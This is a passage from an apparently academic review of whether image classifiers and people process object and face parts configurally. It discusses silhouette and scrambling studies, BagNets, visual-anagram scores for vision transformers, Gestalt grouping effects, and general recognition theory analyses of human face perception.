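Most factorial experiments change an object's features but leave them in place. Other experiments keep the object's parts but move them to new positions, then test whether the network still classifies the object the same way. If it classifies a bear with scrambled parts as a bear just as reliably as an intact one, it does not rely much on where the parts are.

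The simplest classifier that ignores arrangement is a bag of features. It scores every patch of the image separately and averages the scores:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_k(\mathbf{p}_n)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_n$ is the $n$th patch and $s_k$ is the evidence it gives for class $k$. Reordering the patches doesn't change the sum, so every logit stays the same.

### Arrangement without interaction

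A drop in accuracy after scrambling doesn't show which kind of independence fails. As with wide eyes in the earlier table, scrambling might weaken the evidence for a smile, or the network might use a stricter criterion for reporting one. False alarms would help distinguish these two possibilities, but most scrambling studies report only how often the network gave the right label.

A network can also be sensitive to arrangement without any interaction between the parts. Suppose its "face" logit gains 1 if there are eyes in the top half of the picture and 1 if there is a mouth in the bottom half. A normal face scores 2, and a face with the eyes and mouth swapped scores 0. But if we blank out parts of the normal face, the logit is 1 with only the eyes, 1 with only the mouth and 0 with neither, so the interaction contrast is $0 - 1 - 1 + 2 = 0$.

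Another network might add 2 to the logit only when there is a mouth somewhere below a pair of eyes. It would give the normal and swapped faces the same scores as the first network does, but its contrast is 2. Blanking out parts in a factorial design would distinguish the two networks. So would moving the whole face down until the eyes are in the bottom half, because only the first network would lose the evidence from the eyes.

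### Silhouettes and scrambled shapes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the first, they filled the silhouette of one object with the surface of another, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and gave 40 of these pictures to the network VGG-19. Its top-ranked label matched the shape for 5 pictures and the texture for 4. The correct shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000 on average, although people in pilot tests readily named the shapes.

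A follow-up from the same research group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), summarises this result as showing that networks classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. The result is less clear than that, because VGG-19 gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 of the 40 pictures, a split that could easily arise by chance. The difference between artefacts and animals was much larger, with the shape label more probable for 14 of 20 artefacts but only 3 of 20 animals.

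In their fifth experiment, Baker and colleagues scrambled the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The researchers also cut small serrations into the outlines of silhouettes while keeping the overall shape. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks could no longer classify them accurately. The researchers concluded that the networks use local relations between edges and have no access to global shape.

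That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The experiment began with silhouettes that the networks already recognised, so it may have favoured objects with one distinctive part, for which arrangement matters least. Serrations also add many small edges that could be evidence for other classes. A network might detect the overall shape and still give the wrong answer because these edges outweigh it. Baker and colleagues call this the "latency problem", meaning that information may be present in a network but overshadowed by other information. They reply that several tests with different stimuli support the same conclusion. For example, the networks also failed on outline drawings and glass figurines.

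Earlier work reached a more favourable conclusion. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to very small variations in shape, can account for human judgements of shape on several sets of stimuli, and classify about 40% of silhouettes correctly. Baker and colleagues object that such tests don't separate local shape from global shape. The two sets of results are compatible if the networks detect the curve of a handle or the angle of a corner but make little use of how they fit together.

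*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes another experiment by Baker and others that supports this reading. They trained networks to tell squares from circles, then tested them on squares made of small curved pieces and circles made of small corners. The networks consistently classified the squares as circles and the circles as squares.

### Networks that can only use small patches

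Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed how accurately a network can classify images without relating distant parts. Their BagNets resemble an ordinary convolutional network, but each unit receives information from an area at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions reached 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% accuracy, respectively, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while a standard vision transformer reached 76.4%.

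Small patches are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, so training on it may do little to make a network learn how parts are arranged. But this doesn't prove that ordinary networks work like BagNets. Two classifiers can give a photograph the same label using different information, especially when its texture, its parts and their arrangement all indicate the same object.

### Reversed halves and relations between shapes

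Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half of each and rejoined the halves. This keeps nearly all of the outline but puts the two halves in the wrong relation. They concluded that networks lack the sensitivity to configuration that people have.

Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. The flip also leaves the arrangement within each half intact. If an animal's head is in the top half, a network could recognise the animal from the arrangement of its ears, muzzle and neck, whether or not the image had been flipped. Insensitivity to the flip would then mean that the network doesn't compare the two halves, but it might still use the arrangement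 of parts within each one.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* tested whether networks could learn relations between whole shapes. In one task, each picture contained two unfamiliar closed outlines, and the network had to report whether they were the same. The researchers generated 20,000 pictures from 20 shapes, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. When they retrained only the last set of weights in AlexNet, it got 54.4% of the test pictures right, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining all the weights raised this to 82.2%, but accuracy on new shapes was near chance.

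The other tasks gave similar results. A fully retrained network correctly judged whether a dot was inside or outside a closed figure in 74% of pictures, and in about 66% with new kinds of figure, but follow-up tests indicated that it was not using enclosure. Networks also learned to judge which of two polygons had more sides when the polygons had three to five sides, but performed at chance when they had six to ten. People learned every relation from relatively few examples and applied it to new stimuli.

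Judging "same" or "different" is like the earlier task of sorting faces into "matched" and "mismatched", which no linear readout can solve when the effects of the two features simply add, even if both features are perfectly separable. The result for AlexNet's original features therefore doesn't mean that the network processed the shapes dependently or failed to register them. The poor performance on new shapes after full retraining is better evidence of a limitation, because retraining could have created the interaction between features that the task requires.

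### Gestalt grouping as a factorial test

Two dots have a distance between them and an orientation that neither dot has alone. Gestalt psychologists have long studied how such relations make a group of elements look like a whole. One way to measure the effect is to ask people to pick the odd one out of four pictures. Adding the same dot or line to all four can make people much faster, even though it provides no information about the answer, and this speedup is called a configural superiority effect.

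Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the effect in 16 networks. Let $A$ and $B$ be two pictures that differ in the position of a dot, and let $C$ be the context added to both. If $D$ is the distance between the activations for two pictures, the configural effect is

$$CE = \frac{D(AC, BC) - D(A, B)}{D(AC, BC) + D(A, B)}$$

If the distance is 2 without the context and 3 with it, the effect is $1/5 = 0.2$. A negative value means the context made the pictures harder to distinguish.

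This is a 2×2 factorial design that crosses the position of one dot with the presence of the context, although Biscione and Bowers don't present it this way. As with the distances between an object's colours, additive effects would leave the distance between $A$ and $B$ unchanged, so any nonzero configural effect implies a nonzero interaction contrast. The interaction contrast can be nonzero without a configural effect, because the context could change the direction of the difference between $A$ and $B$ without changing its length.

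At the output layer, most convolutional networks trained on labelled images showed superiority effects when the added dots created proximity or a straight line, and about half showed them for orientation. The effects ranked in the same order by size as in people. Vision transformers responded consistently only to proximity. Three of the four self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, showed the opposite effect.

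The context had little effect in early layers and a strong negative effect in middle layers. Biscione and Bowers count this as a difference from people, whose brains seem to group elements before they identify objects. But a strong negative effect is still evidence of interaction, since the middle layers respond differently to a dot when other dots are present. The cause may simply be that a unit's response levels off as more dots appear, so each additional dot makes less difference.

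The results were weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two sets of activations. Cosine similarity, like the correlations in Taylor and Xu's study, can change even when the effects are additive. Here, the shared context can make the two sets of activations point in more similar directions without any interaction, so these results don't count against the first analysis.

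The networks matched people poorly on more complex line drawings. Of the five sets that produced the largest superiority effects in people, three produced them in all the supervised networks and the other two in only three networks. Almost every network also showed superiority for at least one set that made people slower. Across all 17 sets, no network's effects correlated significantly with the human effects at the 1% level.

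The Thatcher effect is another example of an interaction. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. A network shows something similar if the change moves its activations further for upright faces than for inverted ones. Biscione and Bowers cite a 2021 study by Jacob and others that reported the effect in networks, and a later paper by Bowers and others that discusses the limits of such findings. The effect could arise because a network trained on upright faces responds more weakly to everything in an inverted face. This would produce an interaction between the change and the face's orientation without showing that the network uses a specific relation between the eyes and mouth.

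### Two animals from the same sixteen squares

Scrambling an ordinary picture usually leaves no recognisable object. Doshi and colleagues avoided this by making "visual anagrams", pairs of pictures in which the same 16 squares form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network that ignores arrangement cannot recognise both.

They made the pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts and removes part of it until an image appears. At each step, they obtained one prediction for the current picture with a prompt for a wolf. They then rearranged the squares and obtained another with a prompt for an elephant. Finally, they put the second prediction back in the original order and added it to the first:

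$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\!\left(\epsilon^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$ are the two noise predictions, and $\Pi^{-1}$ reverses the rearrangement. Because both predictions shape the same squares, the picture gradually comes to resemble a wolf when the squares are in one order and an elephant when they are in the other. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, so each square in the 4×4 grid is 64 pixels wide. All the prompts asked for a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that surface and colour would not reveal the animal.

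The main set has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the proportion of pairs in which the network classifies both pictures correctly:

$$CSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\hat{y}_i^{(1)} = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{(2)} = y_i^{(2)}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Independent guesses among the nine animals would give $1/81$, or 1.2%. A pure bag of features would score zero even if it classified half of all the pictures correctly, because it gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair.

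The researchers tested 86 trained networks. The table gives some of their scores, with the matching number of pairs.

| Network | Design and training | CSS (%) | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8 | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, self-supervised | 61.1 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, labelled images | 23.6 | 17 |
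| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, labelled images | 16.7 | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | Convolutional, small patches only | 5.5 | 4 |
| BagNet-9 | Convolutional, small patches only | 2.8 | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Convolutional, small patches only | 1.4 | 1 |

The best networks scored almost as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise. This is strong evidence against the general claim that networks can't use the arrangement of parts. It is also consistent with the earlier negative results, which came mostly from convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs.

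Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't predict the CSS well. The SigLIP transformer and the supervised ViT-B/16 classify 75.0% and 76.4% of ImageNet correctly, but their CSS values differ by 54 percentage points. Shape bias, the tendency to choose shape over texture when the two conflict, doesn't predict the CSS well either. Training on pictures with altered textures, training on deliberately misleading images and keeping only the strongest activations all raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the CSS. A network can gain shape bias just by relying less on texture.

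With only 72 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the researchers made a set of 1,440 pairs and tested all the networks again. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99, so the ranking of the networks doesn't depend on the particular pictures in the smaller set.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had reached a less favorable conclusion. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 92 networks and found low to modest sensitivity to configuration throughout. They scored each layer by how similar its activations stayed after a photograph was moved, rotated or resized, minus how similar they stayed after it was scrambled. A network that is very sensitive to arrangement could therefore score low because it does not tolerate rotation. The study also used a different selection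 of networks. Only seven were vision transformers, and it lists none trained on images with text.

### Long-range connections in the middle layers

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the source of the high scores. A vision transformer combines information from different patches of an image through attention, which determines how much each patch draws on every other. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16×16 grid of patches. In a chosen block of layers, the researchers limited each patch to drawing either on patches within one or two steps of it or on patches farther away. The class token, a summary that the network uses for its answer, could still draw on every patch.

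Restricting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced the CSS, especially in the middle blocks, while restricting it to distant patches made little or no difference. Losing long-range attention affected the lower-scoring ViT-B/16 less.

But the two conditions remove very different amounts of information. A patch in the middle of the grid has 13 patches within two steps, including itself, so the first condition cuts it off from 243 of the 256 patches and the second from only 13. The network may need many patches rather than distant ones. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of patches in each condition. The local window is also smaller than one anagram square, which is more than four patches wide, so restricting attention to it disrupts processing within squares as well as between them.

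Another analysis compared the activations for different pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made from the same squares were the most similar, even when they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing squares no longer mattered, and pictures of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, shared squares had the larger effect in every layer. Across all the networks, a higher CSS went with a smaller effect of shared squares in the last layer ($r = -0.70$) and a larger effect of shared animal ($r = 0.80$). The second correlation is to be expected, since a network can hardly score well without representing pictures of the same animal similarly.

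*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, May 2026), a conference abstract, proposes a more specific mechanism. The researchers separated information about each patch's position from information about its content and followed both through the layers. In high-scoring networks, the spatial layout stayed intact into deeper layers, while the content of each patch changed as it took in information from distant parts of the image. Removing the influence of these distant parts in the middle blocks made the CSS fall sharply.

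Of these results, this one comes closest to a failure of encoding separability between parts. If the representation of an ear changes with what the other patches show, the ear is not encoded separably from them. The size of the effect matters because attention makes some influence of this kind almost inevitable in a transformer, but the abstract gives no effect sizes.

### Could a network solve the anagrams another way?

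Where two squares meet, their border creates edges that aren't in either square. A network could perhaps recognise the animal from these borders rather than the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues reply that BagNets are sensitive to such local details and still score near chance. Borders alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, but a more capable network could still combine evidence from several of them.

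The researchers don't discuss another local difference. They cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes 16 pixels from every side. A corner square loses 44% of its area and a central one loses nothing, so how much of a square is visible depends on its position, and the two pictures in a pair don't contain exactly the same pixels after cropping. BagNets could have used this difference too, but their low scores suggest that it helps very little.

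The score could also reflect how networks cope with unusual pictures. A network that recognised 60% of the pictures, with independent errors, would score only 36% even if it were fully sensitive to arrangement. The researchers reply that low-scoring networks can still classify single anagram pictures. But across the networks, the CSS has a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to image noise, so a general ability to handle degraded images may contribute to both. Counting how often a network gives both pictures in a pair the same label would help, because a network that ignores arrangement should make that error.

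The networks also differed in how their answers were chosen. For most of them, the researchers scored each animal by the highest logit among its ImageNet classes. Lizards have 11 such classes and frogs have 3. If the logits were pure noise with equal variance, the highest of 11 would average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of 3 only 0.85, so this rule favours "lizard". SigLIP instead compared each image with text prompts for the categories, so part of its advantage could come from the decision rule rather than its representation of the image. The decision rule can't explain the whole advantage, since EVA-CLIP used ImageNet classes and got the same score.

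A network could in principle get a perfect CSS without any interaction between the parts, by scoring every square according to its position in the frame and adding up the scores, like the network that rewards eyes in the top half. The anagrams would distinguish this network from a bag of features but not from a network that uses relations between parts. Replacing some squares with plain grey ones, separately and together, would turn the anagrams into a factorial test of interaction.

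### Architecture, training data or task

In *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, Jarvers and Neumann write that studies conflict on whether networks use shape. Differences in architecture, training data and task could each explain part of the conflict.

Architecture sets a limit, since BagNets can't relate distant parts however they are trained. But a transformer's long-range connections aren't enough. The supervised ViT-B/16 recognised only five more pairs than ResNet-50, a difference that could easily arise by chance. How a transformer encodes position seems to matter more. Versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the relative positions of patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, while the standard version, which learns a code for each absolute position, scored 23.6%. If the networks were otherwise trained alike, this suggests that the better ones use relations between parts, because a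 network that only checks for parts at fixed places would not need relative positions.

The effect of training data is harder to isolate. SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from far larger collections than ImageNet, so their advantage over the supervised ViT-B/16 could come from the images, the training task or both. The researchers included ResNet-50 networks trained on very large image collections, one on about a billion Instagram images. None was among the top scorers, so more data alone doesn't seem to be enough to give a convolutional network a top score.

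Doshi and colleagues favour the training task as the main explanation. DINOv2 learns to represent a small crop of an image the same way as a larger view, which rewards it for relating parts to the whole. Training on images with text may have a similar effect, because one caption describes the whole scene. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing patches, which they can often do from nearby pixels, and the researchers consider this task insufficient on its own. The explanation is plausible, but they did not train the same network on the same images with different tasks, which would be the most direct test.

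Any explanation also has to account for the opposite ranking in the Gestalt experiments, where supervised convolutional networks behaved most like people and two self-supervised transformers from the earlier DINO family showed inferiority effects. The two studies measured different things. Biscione and Bowers compared distances between activations for dots and lines, and the last layer of a network trained without labels was not trained to separate classes. A network can therefore recognise animals from the arrangement of their parts without grouping dots as people do.

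Other studies train networks to use relations between parts. Doshi and colleagues cite work by Jang, Sinha and Boix on configural processing as a strategy for robust object recognition, and note that such studies typically use artificial images or extra training. These studies therefore show what an architecture can learn, whereas the anagram study tests what networks have already learned from ordinary training.

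The 2025 conference abstract *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* compares a BagNet with a network called ConfigNet on coloured digits. When the researchers shuffled the colours so that they no longer went with particular digits, the BagNet's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, while ConfigNet still got 42.6% right. When they removed the shapes and left only the colours, the BagNet got 80.2% right and ConfigNet 21.7%. The abstract presents this as evidence that its training method can steer networks towards global processing. But a digit's shape includes both local curves and their arrangement, and the experiment would need a test with rearranged strokes to show which ConfigNet was using.

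## How people compare with classifiers on the same dimensions

No published study seems to have fitted GRT to an image classifier, but psychologists have applied it many times to how people perceive faces. Their results are the obvious standard for judging a network, but whether the same two features pass a test can depend on the task, the method of analysis and the observers' training.

### Eyes and mouths in three tasks

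Mestry and colleagues analysed data from six people, who judged the eyes and the mouth (or the top and bottom halves) of a face separately on every trial. In the size task, people decided whether each feature was the same size as in a face they had just studied. A changed feature was 20% larger. In the identity task, they compared the halves of two composite faces. In the orientation task, they saw one face for 120 milliseconds and decided whether its eyes and mouth were the right way up relative to the rest of the face. Participants did each task with upright and inverted faces, and did the whole experiment three times, which gave 324 trials for each kind of stimulus in each condition.

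Perceptual separability failed mostly in the orientation task. The table gives the average d′ for that task. A feature is "normal" if it is the right way up relative to the face and "odd" otherwise.

| Faces | Eyes, with normal mouth | Eyes, with odd mouth | Mouth, with normal eyes | Mouth, with odd eyes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Upright | 2.39 | 2.20 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Inverted | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

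In upright faces, odd eyes lowered d′ for the mouth by a third, whereas an odd mouth lowered d′ for the eyes by only 8%. If decisional separability holds, the mouth isn't perceptually separable from the eyes. People could hardly judge the mouth in inverted faces, so d′ for the mouth had almost no room to fall. This may be why inverted faces mostly passed the test, a result that also fits the common view that people process only upright faces as wholes. An odd mouth lowered d′ for the eyes by about the same proportion in inverted faces (6%) as in upright ones.

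In the identity task, which resembles the composite task, the failures were mostly decisional. People's d′ for one half didn't depend reliably on whether the other half had changed, but their criterion did. It averaged −0.08 when the other half was the same and 0.11 when it was different, with negative values indicating a bias towards answering "same". People therefore tended to give both halves the same answer. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the values and the other analyses support the direction given here.) A classifier with a fixed cut-off on each readout can't reproduce this effect, however closely its layers match human perception.

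### Correlations within one face

The evidence on perceptual independence is harder to interpret because two analyses gave different results. Mestry and colleagues found only one failure in the whole experiment when they compared response rates, the standard method, but found failures in every task when they fitted probit models, which estimate the correlation between the two judgements directly.

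Simulations explain part of the discrepancy. Mestry and colleagues generated 1,000 confusion matrices, with 250 trials per stimulus, from a simulated observer whose percepts of one stimulus had a correlation of 0.5. The standard comparison detected the correlation in none of the matrices, while probit models detected it in 93%. When d′ is 2, an ordinary chi-squared test of association on these data would average about 20, well above the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so the problem was the comparison rather than the data. Earlier GRT studies of faces used the same kind of comparison and rarely found failures of perceptual independence, so their negative results are weak evidence for independence.

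The probit models often produced false correlations when the simulated observer used a tilted decision bound, and these had the same sign for all four stimuli. In the real data the signs differed between stimuli, so Mestry and colleagues think the correlations there are genuine.

The same pattern of signs appears in a very different experiment. In addition to the study of angry and happy faces described earlier, Fitousi had 24 people identify the emotion and gender of angry and surprised faces. Their accuracy was 68.4%, and in the GRT-wIND analysis, every kind of independence again failed. The table compares the correlations. Level 1 means "normal" or "same size" in the first four rows, and "angry" and "male" in the last two.

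| Features | Both at level 1 | Only the first at level 2 | Only the second at level 2 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orientation of eyes and mouth, upright | 0.46 | −0.41 | −0.43 | −0.07 |
| Orientation of eyes and mouth, inverted | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| Size of eyes and mouth, upright | 0.34 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.08 |
| Size of eyes and mouth, inverted | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
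| Emotion (angry or happy) and gender | 0.40 | −0.36 | −0.41 | 0.72 |
| Emotion (angry or surprised) and gender | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.55 | 0.89 |

Fitousi takes the signs of the correlations as evidence that the link between anger and men has strong perceptual sources, so that an angry man who looks more masculine also looks angrier. But the four distributions share the same two axes, so if masculinity goes with anger, the correlation should be positive for all four kinds of face. For happy men it is −0.36, which on these axes means that those who looked more masculine also looked happier.

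Variation in how well people saw the face would explain the alternating signs without any link between the features. Suppose an observer sees the face clearly on half the trials, and the evidence for each feature then averages 2 units on the correct side of its cut-off. On the other half, the observer blinks or looks away, and the evidence for each feature averages 0, which is the cut-off. The noise has a variance of 1 and is independent between features. Mixing the two kinds of trial raises the variance of each feature from 1 to 2 and produces a covariance of 1 or −1, so the correlation is 0.5 when both features are at the same level and −0.5 when they aren't.

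Averaging the four correlations in two ways roughly separates the effect of a perceptual link between anger and masculinity from that of shared variation in clarity. A perceptual link should appear in the plain average, which in Fitousi's experiments is 0.09 for happy faces and 0.30 for surprised ones. Shared variation in clarity should appear when we reverse the sign for the two mixed kinds of face before averaging, which gives 0.47 in both experiments. Shared variation in clarity therefore looks like the larger influence, though the features may also be linked, especially for the surprised faces.

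Lapses of attention would also explain one of the main findings of Mestry and colleagues. The correlation for normal faces was 0.46 when the face was upright and about zero when it was inverted, which they took as evidence that people encode relations between features only in upright faces. But people could barely judge the mouth of an inverted face even when paying attention, so a lapse could hardly make their judgments worse. In the size task, where people judged inverted faces nearly as well as upright ones, the correlations were similar for both.

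A lapse of attention that affects both percepts violates perceptual independence as GRT defines it, because it makes the percepts vary together. But it isn't evidence that one feature changes how the other looks. A network that receives the same picture with fresh pixel noise on each trial has no such lapses, so it would differ from people on this test even if it combined features the same way.

### Two answers from one set of data

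Soto, Vucovich and colleagues (2014) applied GRT-wIND to identity and expression in *General recognition theory with individual differences*. People identified four pictures, which showed two men with neutral or sad expressions, after seeing each for about 17 milliseconds. The analysis, which covered 24 people, indicated that expression affected the perception of identity but identity didn't affect the perception of expression. Decisional separability failed in both directions, more consistently for expression.

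Several earlier studies with Garner's sorting task found the opposite asymmetry, in which identity was separable from expression but not vice versa. Soto and colleagues suggest that people's decision strategies may have differed between studies and distorted the earlier tests.

Their own data show that the method of analysis matters. For comparison, they also fitted ordinary GRT models to each person separately, assuming decisional separability. In the best-fitting models, both features were perceptually separable for 12 people, only identity for 8, only expression for 3 and neither for 1. These fits give at most weak support to the asymmetry found in the sorting studies.

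GRT-wIND fitted better than the individual models for 18 of the 24 people, although it used slightly fewer parameters in total (160 against 166). This somewhat supports its assumption that everyone perceives the faces alike. But an individual model with all 12 available parameters would have matched each person's responses almost perfectly. The selection procedure chose simpler models with 5 to 10 parameters, so the comparison depends partly on how heavily the procedure penalised complexity.

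One picture may also have influenced the results. People made errors on 10–12% of trials for three of the pictures and on 27% for the fourth, which showed the second man looking sad. They misjudged his expression on 18% of trials and his identity on 14%, each more than twice as often as for any other picture. With only one picture for each combination of features, the effect of an unclear photograph can look like an interaction between the features. Using several photographs for each combination avoids this problem but introduces differences between pictures, as in Fitousi's experiments.

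People seem to process some facial properties independently. *Face Shape and Motion Are Perceptually Separable* used tightly controlled faces and a GRT analysis designed to avoid mistaking decision strategies for perception, and concluded that people perceive face shape and motion separably. A network that treated every pair of facial properties as integral would therefore also differ from people.

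### What training changes

Separability can also change with experience. To test this, researchers need dimensions that nobody has learned, which they make by morphing faces. They gradually blend one unfamiliar face into another to create the first dimension, do the same with a second pair, and then combine the two dimensions. According to *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity*, people see the combined faces as separate individuals rather than as values on two dimensions, so the dimensions start out integral.

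Goldstone and Steyvers trained people to sort such faces by one dimension and then changed the category boundary. People did better after the boundary turned by 90° than by 45°, although the 90° turn moved more faces into the other category. They had apparently learned the two dimensions themselves. However, as Blunden and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't confirm that people then processed the dimensions separably.

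In Soto and Ashby's *Categorization training increases the perceptual separability of novel dimensions* (2015), nineteen people completed 1,944 training trials, sorting faces by one morphed dimension while ignoring another. The test then paired the trained dimension with one they had never seen. A control group took the same test without training.

In the sorting task, varying the irrelevant dimension lowered the control group's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and slowed its median responses by 23 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 points and 3 milliseconds for the trained group. The difference between the groups was significant for accuracy but not quite for speed ($p = 0.057$). Both groups still failed the stricter tests of marginal response and response-time invariance, although the trained group's failures were smaller. Training therefore made the dimension more separable, but not completely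 separable.

The researchers then ran an identification task and analysed the results with GRT-wIND. Perceptual separability of the trained dimension clearly failed in the control group ($\chi^2 = 38.5$, with four degrees of freedom) but not in the trained group ($\chi^2 = 1.8$), and the groups differed significantly. The untrained dimension was non-separable in both groups. The controls' decision bounds were also tilted, typically by about 30°, while the trained group's clustered around the vertical. That difference was not quite significant ($p = 0.051$).

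This is good evidence that experience can make a dimension more separable, but it doesn't show that learning categories was the cause. The controls weren't trained on other faces or another rule, so they had far less practice telling faces apart. In the identification experiment, the trained group had also already done the sorting task with the same dimension. A control group that sorted the same faces by the other dimension would settle this. Soto and Ashby also excluded people who failed to learn the sorting task. This removed 14 of the 30 controls but only 2 of the 19 trained people, so the remaining controls were the more able ones.

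A classifier has usually had extensive training on its categories, so if it differs from people who are new to the stimuli, either the kind of system or the amount of practice could be the reason. An experimenter could test the network before and after it learned the same morphed dimension, as Soto and Ashby compared people with and without training.

Separability varies by degrees with both training and the choice of dimensions, so it makes little sense to compare people and networks only on whether a pair of dimensions is separable. The map experiments by Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov ranked pairs of visual properties by how separable they were. Comparing such a ranking with a network's ranking of the same pairs would be more informative than comparing results for any single pair.

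### Response times and pooled evidence

GRT describes what people perceive and decide, but not how they combine features over time. Psychologists study that with systems factorial technology, a method due to Townsend and Nozawa. The experimenter makes each feature either easy or hard to process, in a factorial design, and measures response times. The mean interaction contrast is

$$MIC = RT_{\text{hard, hard}} - RT_{\text{hard, easy}} - RT_{\text{easy, hard}} + RT_{\text{easy, easy}}$$

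The arithmetic is the same as for the interaction contrast of a layer's activations. Suppose one feature takes exactly 200 milliseconds to process if it is easy and 300 if it is hard. The table shows the total time for two features.

| How the features combine | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | MIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One after the other | 400 | 500 | 600 | 0 |
| In parallel, stopping when the first is done | 200 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
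| In parallel, waiting for both | 200 | 300 | 300 | −100 |
| Coactively | 100 | 120 | 150 | 10 |

In coactive processing, evidence from both features adds to a single total, and the person responds when that total reaches a threshold. If one feature alone would reach the threshold in 200 milliseconds and the other in 300, together they reach it in 120, because $1/200 + 1/300 = 1/120$.

Coactive processing and stopping at the first feature both give a positive contrast, so researchers also compute the contrast for the proportion of responses slower than each time $t$. The resulting curve is never negative if people stop at the first feature, but dips below zero before it rises if processing is coactive. The method assumes that making the eyes harder to process slows only the processing of the eyes. This assumption is a kind of separability, and the conclusions are unreliable if it is false.

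*From Global-to-Local?* equates holistic processing with coactivation and reports that tests with faces have not found coactivation. *Navon letters and composite faces* cites experiments by Fitousi and by Cheng and others in which people processed the parts of composite faces one after the other or in parallel. Yet composite faces produce the composite effect, in which people fail to ignore one half of a face while judging the other.

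The two findings are compatible. A person who processes both halves in parallel and waits for both will also have an answer for the irrelevant half, which can interfere with the correct one. The Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, involves a similar conflict and can be explained without assuming that the word and its colour merge. Cheng and Little point out that several models of processing can produce the composite effect. A failure of selective attention therefore doesn't by itself show that people merge the halves.

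Richler and colleagues define holistic processing as a failure of selective attention. They defend their version of the composite task because it separates faces from other objects, predicts how well people recognise faces, and gives larger effects as people become expert with other kinds of object. These are good reasons to consider the measure useful. The response-time results are evidence only against the further claim that the effect comes from pooled evidence. Hosseini and Soto note that the same two dimensions can interact under one definition and be independent under another.

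Under the stricter definition, a network's processing can be holistic even when its features contribute additively. The classifier described earlier adds 1 to its "face" logit for eyes in the top half and 1 for a mouth in the bottom half, which puts both features into one pool. If such a logit drove a decision that built up over time, the processing would be coactive and therefore holistic, although the interaction contrast of the logit is zero.

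### Whether the named dimensions are the right ones

In all these experiments, the experimenter chose which dimensions to test. The choice is arbitrary for morphed faces, since any direction through the space of faces could serve as a dimension. Eyes and mouths seem like natural dimensions only because people already describe faces that way, and a network may represent the same faces along directions that have no name.

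Soto and Ashby describe an experiment by Foard and Kemler-Nelson in which people learned a rule for sorting colours and were then tested on new colours. They could transfer the rule when it used brightness or saturation, but not when it used a direction halfway between them. People therefore seem to have privileged access to brightness and saturation even though the two are integral, so dimensions can be psychologically real without being separable.

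The same test would work for a network. An experimenter could retrain a classifier on a boundary along a named dimension, then rotate the boundary by 45° or 90° and count how many more images the classifier needs to relearn the categories. If the network has not learned the named dimensions, it should need more images after the 90° rotation, because that rotation changes the category of about half the stimuli in a circular arrangement, while a 45° rotation changes only a quarter. If it relearns faster after the 90° rotation, as people did, that suggests it has learned the named dimensions.

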